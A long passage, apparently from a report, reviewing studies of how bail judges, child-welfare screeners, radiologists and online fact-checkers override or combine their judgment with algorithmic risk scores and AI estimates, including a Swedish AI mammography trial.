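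To calculate M for the algorithm, the researchers still had to estimate how the low-scoring defendants in jail would have behaved if released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants below some score, and 14% of those released misbehave. Another releases 90%, and 15% misbehave. A straight line through the two points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misbehavior rate if everyone below that score went free. The real calculation used many judges and repeated this estimate at many scores. At most scores, a large number of judges released nearly everyone, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

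Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

According to both the working paper and the published article, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. The working paper reports that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to treat differently. About 20% made overrides that beat chance but not the algorithm. These judges probably had some useful information but still made the court's decisions worse by acting on it.

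The risk scores predicted well, nearly as well as a more sophisticated algorithm like the one Kleinberg and colleagues developed. People may have more to contribute when the scores are faulty. A later section describes child-welfare staff who caught many such scores.

### What separated the better judges

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the court would have trouble identifying them. The estimate of their share is more dependable than the estimates for individual judges, which are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. Their backgrounds also offer little help, because they resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

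The good and bad judges also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records. So although limiting the number of overrides might help the firms in the hiring study, it would restrict both groups of judges.

The difference seems to lie in the judges' private information about the defendants, which appears to have helped the better judges and misled the others. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the original algorithm also had. The new algorithm imitated how the judges used those facts but lacked their private information. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the others did worse than theirs.

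The researchers found several habits behind this. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predicted more. They also set money bail more often. A defendant's ability to pay is a poor guide to risk, so some dangerous defendants may have gone free and some harmless ones may have stayed in jail. The more accurate judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or mental-health counselling.

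After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate judges jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Misconduct at a given release rate did not detectably change, so these judges had become stricter but no better at choosing whom to jail.

In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to set money bail, while the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could teach judges to consider a defendant's finances. This is plausible, but the comparison does not show that training would work. The better judges may consider different facts because they are good at reading a file, and telling others to consider the same facts would not necessarily teach them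 that skill.

### Aims that a score leaves out

An override counts as a mistake here if it leads to a shorter stay in the job or more misconduct. But a recruiter might knowingly hire a fast worker who will leave early, and a judge might care most about preventing violence. The override could then be sensible even though it scores badly in the study.

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether recruiters were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, covering 62,427 workers. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people; the estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate rules out a gain of more than about 1% of average output for a one-standard-deviation rise in exceptions, which is small compared with the 6% loss in length of stay.

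The check covers only workers who finished training and began producing, so it leaves out those who quit in the first weeks. It also covers only one other aim, output per hour. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the recruiters' primary duty was to fill vacancies. A recruiter under pressure may choose a red applicant who can start on Monday over a green one who needs two weeks. An employer without enough staff to answer the phones might approve, but output per hour would not show the benefit.

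The objection has less force in the bail study because the law gave the judges only one aim. They had to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and they could consider other facts only as evidence of those risks. Angelova and colleagues still tested whether some judges put more weight on certain kinds of misconduct. They repeated the analysis for missed court dates, new crime and violent crime separately, and again with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar each time.

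Deliberate favouritism based on race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge cannot explain much of the gap, because the results were similar within groups defined by these characteristics. A judge who was lenient with the young, say, might look inaccurate across all defendants while ranking defendants correctly within each age group. The tests could still miss a preference based on something the data do not record, such as whether a defendant cares for a sick parent. The law did not allow the judges to consider that for its own sake, but someone might think it should.

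Sentencing is different because judges may legitimately consider several aims, while a risk score usually predicts only some of what they care about. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied courts that gave judges a prediction of future offending when they sentenced people for serious crimes. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences, and those with lower scores received shorter ones. Comparing reoffending rates cannot show whether a judge who did not follow the score predicted the risk badly or thought the crime deserved a different punishment.

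### When the recommendation has its own effect

A judge's decision to override may also depend on the consequences for the judge. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright separates this effect from that of the prediction itself and finds it consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can cite the recommendation in their defence only if it favoured release.

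In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, too, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the score rose from 5 to 6 and the recommendation switched from release to detention. So an organisation can change how often people override an algorithm by changing the recommendation or who gets the blame, even if it gives them no new facts.

Some overrides appear to have helped in parole. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied officers who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation about how closely to supervise someone released from prison. They used the random assignment of officers to parolees whose scores were near the cutoffs between recommended supervision levels. When officers raised the level of supervision, reoffending consistently fell.

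This is good for the public, but it is weaker evidence that the officers had private information, because close supervision may prevent crime whoever receives it. To show that officers chose the right people, researchers would have to compare the parolees the officers chose with the same number moved to closer supervision at random.

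## Child-welfare screeners who received miscalculated scores

Unlike the bail judges, who overrode a score that predicted well, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, worked with some scores that were wrong because of a software fault that lasted about a year and a half. Researchers later recalculated the scores, so they could check whether staff had followed the displayed score or the correct one. Few other real workplaces offer such good evidence that people can make up for a machine's mistakes.

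### The hotline and its score

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener and a manager decide whether the county should investigate the family. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. The county can investigate or dismiss the others, which its human services department calls general protective service referrals (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Investigating a family whose child is safe is a wrong refusal, because it burdens people who did nothing to deserve it, and dismissing a report about a child in danger is a wrong acceptance.

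Since August 2016, staff have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and how likely the child was to be reported again within two years if it did not. It used county records of earlier reports, crime, public assistance and mental-health treatment, but not what the caller had just said. Staff saw the highest score that either prediction gave to any child in the family.

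*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the screener took the call, looked up the family's records and wrote a recommendation before running the tool. The screener then passed everything to the manager, who made the final decision. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, but the manager could still dismiss the report by documenting the reasons.

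### Following the right score instead of the displayed one

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero. A parent with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. The researchers reran the tool on the correct records and compared the results with the scores that staff had seen up to December 2017. They excluded the reports that staff had no choice about, which left 11,802. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

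The researchers first checked that the tool had changed screeners' decisions, since screeners who ignored the scores could not have been misled by them. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but the kinds of reports they investigated changed. Among reports whose recalculated score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

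When the displayed and recalculated scores differed, staff decisions corresponded more closely to the recalculated score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Staff were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

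Staff were less good at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated these families less often only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale. Managers and screeners overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that the tool had applied by mistake, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. So they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but most families with a wrong label were still investigated. Staff therefore prevented missed investigations better than unnecessary ones. This may be partly because the fault erased history, so most of the badly wrong scores were probably too low.

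Later service decisions suggest that staff were right to investigate the families whose displayed scores were too low. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those with too low a score, compared with 15% of the others. But this evidence is not fully independent, because the investigators may have relied on the same family history that raised the recalculated score.

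The recalculated scores are also imperfect because records change as a case develops, and an investigation may itself add information that raises the score. Staff would then appear to have spotted a risk that the county recorded only because of the investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

### How they could get it right

The screeners had private information from the call and could open the county's records to see the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the screeners had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool didn't display the facts behind its scores. If it had, the screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

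Screeners did not have to notice that a score was wrong to correct it. A screener who had already written a sensible recommendation could just stick to it. This is as good for the child as noticing the error, but it is worse for the organisation, because staff who work around a bad score this way do not warn anyone that the program needs repair. The researchers' remark about displaying the underlying facts implies that the hotline's staff had not detected the fault itself.

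Overriding a faulty score is also an easier test than the one the bail judges mostly failed. Researchers have to compare the hotline staff's decisions with the correct scores to find out whether the staff improved on the tool when it worked.

### Staff against the corrected tool

Cheng and colleagues made this comparison for reports from August 2016 to May 2018. They asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every report with a recalculated score of 15 or more and dismissed the rest. They were mainly interested in the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. After they finished the paper, the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a better version. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses that version.

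| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Racial gap, staff using the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Accurate decisions, staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |

In both versions, the tool alone would have produced more than twice the gap that staff did. In the corrected data, the staff's gap was only slightly wider before they had the tool, so the tool doesn't seem to have made them much more even-handed. More likely, they kept it from widening the gap.

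The comparison is imperfect because, in the corrected data, the tool alone would have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. But under a much stricter rule, with the county investigating only reports that had the mandatory label, the gap between Black and white children would still have been about 12 points, so the cut-off does not explain the whole difference. A narrower gap is also not necessarily fairer, because the two groups may not have faced the same danger on average.

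The accuracy result is much weaker, and the corrected data reversed it. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as accurate if neither happened. But the county's decision affects these outcomes, since a child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say whether staff or the tool was more accurate.

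### What the staff said they were doing

Cheng's team also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four managers in July 2021. Nine of the thirteen said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. A family that pays a private therapist, for instance, does not appear in the county's mental-health records.

In one case the researchers watched, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already locked up. The family had used public mental-health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because a home visit would not help a child who was not living there. In another case the score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and bad teeth, and one or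 two of these would not have been enough.

Black families in the county are more likely to appear in such records, so a screener who discounts old records will tend to narrow the racial gap without trying to. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by one of the researchers, describes a screener who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. One manager called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consciously allow for racial bias in who gets reported, though not in the tool's arithmetic.

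These interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers showed staff the racial statistics before asking about them. The staff's theory of the tool may also be partly wrong, since the county says receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

The tool also didn't measure what staff thought mattered. It predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, while staff wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge. As in sentencing, an override may therefore reflect a different aim.

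### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare real decisions with hypothetical ones. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment with a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. This tool also did not use the new allegation, and staff could look up nearly all the information it did use.

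Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but they did not simply follow it. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the tool, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate reports about high-scoring children.

Children in the group with scores still did better, with 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child. This estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), and Grimon and Mills had put the fall at 29% in a January 2025 draft. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved slightly, and the change was just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046).

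If the number of investigations did not change, the teams must have been choosing different children. Random assignment meant that both groups began with similar risks. Among the children the teams did not investigate, those in the group with scores later had less of this hospital-recorded harm, which suggests that the teams were leaving safer children alone. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6% in the other group.

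The teams' notes give some idea of how this happened. When teams had a score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the current allegation. A high score also does not mean that another visit would help. In the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

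Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate relies on modelling, because the county could not legally leave the decision to an algorithm. The trial also does not show that people catch faulty scores, because the tool was working properly.

Staff elsewhere have responded more directly to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw it ordered more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The change in reports may not match the change in harm, however. In Colorado, injuries appeared to fall with no clear change in the number of repeat reports.

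### Where the result might not hold

Screeners in Allegheny County could correct the tool because they had a second source of evidence. Michigan's fraud investigators often lacked one because they applied the same faulty wage rule as the computer. The screeners also formed their own view before seeing the score, which should have made them less likely to anchor on a wrong score.

The size of the errors probably matters too. Most of the Allegheny errors were small, and the clearest corrections came where the score had hidden a serious history. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention only to very high or very low scores, and seldom changed a decision to match even those. In such an office, a middling score would make little difference to decisions,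 whether it was correct or slightly wrong.

Staff also need time to look beyond the score. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. The bail hearings usually took less than five minutes. But teams presumably talked longer because a case was hard, so the trial does not show that longer discussions would improve decisions in general.

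Experience may be the hardest condition to maintain. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the algorithm's scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. The newer workers would have been more exposed to a fault like Allegheny's, though this doesn't prove they would miss more errors.

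Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as part of the county's screening process. Since 2018 the tool has predicted only foster care and not repeat reports, so the evidence about miscalculated scores concerns a version that the county no longer uses. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of such tools, reported in April that a federal judge had allowed a disabled couple to sue over the removal of their child. The defendants are all people, but the tool may still come up in court. It has been in use for ten years and turnover among screeners is high, so many of today's screeners have probably never worked without it.

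## Radiologists and fact-checkers shown a machine's estimate

The child-welfare screeners wrote a recommendation before they saw a score, and many kept to it when the score was wrong. In many other jobs, people see the machine's estimate while they are still deciding, so they have to combine it with their own impression.

In experiments, people who see an AI's estimate often do worse than the AI alone, and in some cases worse than they would have done without it. In principle, they should do at least as well as either the AI or an unaided person, because they can ignore an accurate estimate or copy it, whichever works better. They should do better still if the person and the AI each have information the other lacks. They must therefore lose accuracy through the way they combine the estimate with what they already know, or because they look less carefully once they have it.

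### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2023, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists looked at old cases from Stanford's hospital, estimated the probability of each condition, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

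The radiologists always saw the X-ray. They were also randomly shown an AI's estimate of each probability, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so it lacked the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results that the history gave radiologists.

Radiologists are expensive to recruit and differ greatly in skill, so the researchers mainly compared each radiologist's performance under different conditions. One group of 159 radiologists read 60 patients' cases each, 15 with each of four combinations of information. Another 33 read the same 60 cases four times, with different information each time and at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

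Many of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only when a radiologist suspects something. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists. The results were similar under several other definitions.

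The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's did not.

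When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdicts by 4%.

Average accuracy did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's estimate was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. The estimates helped those who would otherwise have been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who would have been confident that the patient did not have the condition. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

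Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the group performed about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the scans. Inexperience with the tool is harder to rule out. The radiologists studied 50 examples of its output beforehand, and about 60% had used some kind of AI at work, but they did not have years of experience with this one.

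### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with a formula in odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they do not:

log(odds with the AI) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds without the AI)

The strength of a piece of evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly gives full weight to their own evidence (d = 1) and to the part of the AI's evidence that they did not already have (b = 1). The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

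Underweighting the AI's estimate would not by itself make anyone less accurate. A radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough changes too few decisions, though each change is an improvement. The harm comes from a form of the correlation neglect described earlier. Radiologists treat the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray and they have already seen much of the AI's evidence.

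Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a condition. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 12 of these 20, and of 16 of the 80 healthy patients. Of the 28 patients with a shadow, 12 have the condition, so a radiologist who sees a shadow should put the probability at 43%. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so its estimate is also 43%. The radiologist should stay at 43% after seeing this estimate, because it adds no new information.

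A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will get a different answer. The shadow is three times as common among patients with the condition as among patients without it, so it raises the odds from 20:80 to 60:80. The radiologist then takes the estimate as another piece of evidence of the same strength and triples the odds again, to 180:80, or a probability of 69%.

If patients need treatment when the probability is above 50%, the radiologist alone would treat none of the 28 and make 12 mistakes. With the AI, the same radiologist would treat all 28 and make 16 mistakes, even though the AI's estimate was exactly right. Underweighting the AI reduces the error in the radiologist's estimate, which would be 51% instead of 69% with the experiment's values of b and d. In this example, that is still above 50%, so the radiologist would still treat all 28.

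Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. If 10% of patients have a condition, an AI estimate of 30% looks like evidence for it. But a radiologist who has seen a worrying shadow and thinks the probability is 60% should perhaps find 30% reassuring, because the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow. In the experiment, AI estimates between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

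The researchers sorted the readings by how double counting would affect them. In 25% of readings, it would move the radiologist in the right direction and not too far, and the AI improved accuracy considerably. In 52% the direction was right but the radiologist might go too far, and in 23% the direction was wrong. Accuracy fell in both of those groups. The researchers registered the experiment in advance but fitted this model of the radiologists' reasoning afterwards. The model still reproduced the harm from middling estimates, which a model with underweighting alone could not.

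### When the suggestion is wrong

A definite but mistaken estimate can do much more damage than an uncertain one. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

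| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | about 25 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | about 26 |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | about 29 |

The last column follows from the other two. Copying every suggestion would have scored 28, and only the most experienced group did better, by a small margin. In the supervision model's terms, experience more than doubled the detection rate but left the false-override rate at about 20%. Even the very experienced readers would stop being useful once the machine was right more than about 72% of the time.

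The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have judged correctly without help. A real product would also be wrong less than 30% of the time, and the ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

These radiologists seem to have trusted the machine too much, while those in the chest X-ray experiment gave it too little weight. The two results are compatible because a category is easier to copy than a probability, and someone who cannot tell when a machine is wrong may well reject good suggestions and accept bad ones.

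### Predicting how people will use an estimate

An organisation could show people the AI's exact estimate, a rough version of it, or nothing, and it could let the AI decide some cases alone. There are too many such arrangements to test each one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a way to use a single experiment to predict how well each would work.

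The researchers recruited 1,501 Americans online and gave each of them 30 statements based on Wikipedia, of which about 65% were true. Participants gave the probability that each statement was true and could search the internet first. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize that grew with their accuracy. Beside each statement they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a language model without internet access. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so that about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

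The curve V(x), drawn from the answers, gives the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI's estimate is x. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following it.

The researchers call V a sufficient statistic because it is all a designer needs to know about the people. To predict the accuracy of an arrangement, the designer works out which estimates people would see, reads their accuracy for each one off the curve, and takes the average. The designer doesn't need to know whether people are biased, lazy or badly informed, because the curve already includes the effects of these traits on accuracy.

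The curve dips in the middle, so showing people an average instead of exact estimates would make them less accurate. People were right about 73% of the time when the estimate was 24%, and about 79% of the time when it was 81%. If an organisation had equal numbers of both kinds of statement and showed people the exact estimate for each one, they would be right about 76% of the time. If it showed them only the average of 52.5% for every statement, they would be right a little over 62% of the time.

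The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or the mix of cases behind it. To test this, the researchers tried five arrangements with another 2,000 people.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | not tested |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
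| People decide everything and see a low, middle or high estimate | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see exact estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest miss was for people working without the AI's estimates, who did better than the curve implied. This is probably because people also find statements with confident AI estimates somewhat easier, so the assumption is not exactly true.

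### Overconfidence and effort

Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers responded too little to the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a different cause. The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimates nearly the right weight but gave their own information far too much. When they reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight given to the AI's estimates would raise it by 0.1.

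Overrating one's own evidence and underrating a machine's can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, and that a person's own search suggests a 75% chance that a statement is true, while the AI's independent estimate is 25%. The evidence is equally strong on both sides, so the right answer is 50%. If we apply the formula from the radiology experiment, the fact-checkers' weights were about 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's, which gives 71%. The radiologists' weights give 66%. Both groups would think the statement is probably true, although the fact-checkers overrated their own evidence and the radiologists underrated the AI's.

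The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a reasonable guess, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The fact-checkers, for instance, learned the right answer after every statement. This may have taught them how far to trust the AI, although they remained overconfident.

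The AI's estimates also affected how hard people tried. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. People who saw exact estimates consulted outside sources for 63% of statements, against 69% for those who saw none. This drop in effort did little harm. On statements that the AI rated as probably false (below 25%), the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by about 2.7 percentage points, and elsewhere the effect was too small to detect. People were fairly sensible to save their effort for statements the AI was unsure about.

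### Sorting cases by the machine's confidence

The best arrangement in the fact-checking experiment used the AI's decision when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and sent the other cases to people. This was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone. People therefore improved accuracy, provided they handled only the cases where the AI's estimate was uncertain.

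Showing people the AI's estimates for the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People learn little from an estimate near 50%, and the AI has already decided the cases where they would learn a lot from its estimate. The researchers also calculated that if a computer had combined each person's answer with the AI's estimate in the best possible way, accuracy would have been 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% from simple sorting.

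Sorting also saved labour. When people decided every statement with the AI's help, they spent an average of 45 seconds on each. When the AI decided the confident cases, the average over all statements fell to 20 seconds, or 16 seconds if people did not see the AI's estimates for the remaining statements.

The radiology experiment supports a similar policy. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that each reading costs $10 and calculated who should assess each patient for cloudy areas in the lungs. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about half, and most of these without seeing the AI's estimate. Radiologists who combined evidence correctly would always do better with the estimate, so training might eventually justify a different policy.

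Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since proposed that hospitals separate the roles of radiologists and AI more clearly. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes three versions of the proposal. In the first, the AI gathers the patient's background before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI then drafts the report. In the third, the AI decides routine cases alone and radiologists take the ambiguous ones.

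Sorting works only if the AI's confidence is justified. The fact-checking researchers had about 42,000 statements with known answers for calibrating their AI. A hospital or benefits office may have far fewer such cases, which makes random checks on the cases where the AI is confident even more important.

A better AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol (a leading model in mid-2026) with internet access.

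| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see exact estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimates | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people in the sorted arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

These figures come from a sample of 5,000 statements, so those for GPT-4o differ slightly from the earlier ones. With the older model, giving people the final word on every statement would do slightly better than the AI alone, but with the newer one it would do more than three percentage points worse. Even the best way of involving people would improve on the newer model by only 0.3 percentage points.

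The comparison probably understates the newer model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined were on statements whose official answer was wrong or ambiguous. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates exactly as they did to the older one's, which nobody has tested.

### The average of 106 experiments

Results like these are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, usually considered a small effect, and 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. Someone who compares assisted people only with unassisted ones will therefore usually conclude that the combination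 works, and miss that the AI might have done better alone.

People and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks where people had to choose between options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, showed signs of a gain, but few of the experiments studied them, so that average is uncertain.

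If people respond too little to the AI, that would explain much of the first pattern. Someone who mostly ignores the AI gives up most of its advantage if they are worse than it at the task, but loses little if they are better, and may still pick up a few useful corrections. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so losses may now be more common than the average suggests.

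### A breast-screening trial

The best evidence from a working medical service is more encouraging. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one that used AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, it was the first randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to finish.

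The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, which implies that only about one mammogram in eight went to two readers.

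Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The first and third rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women recalled for further tests, per 1,000 women | about 15 | about 15 |
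| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sending a woman home with an undetected cancer is a wrong acceptance, and recalling a healthy woman is a wrong refusal. The new procedure found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, whereas a stricter reader would reduce wrong acceptances by making more wrong refusals.

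The evidence on missed cancers is weaker than some headlines suggested. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with the AI, and they succeeded. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

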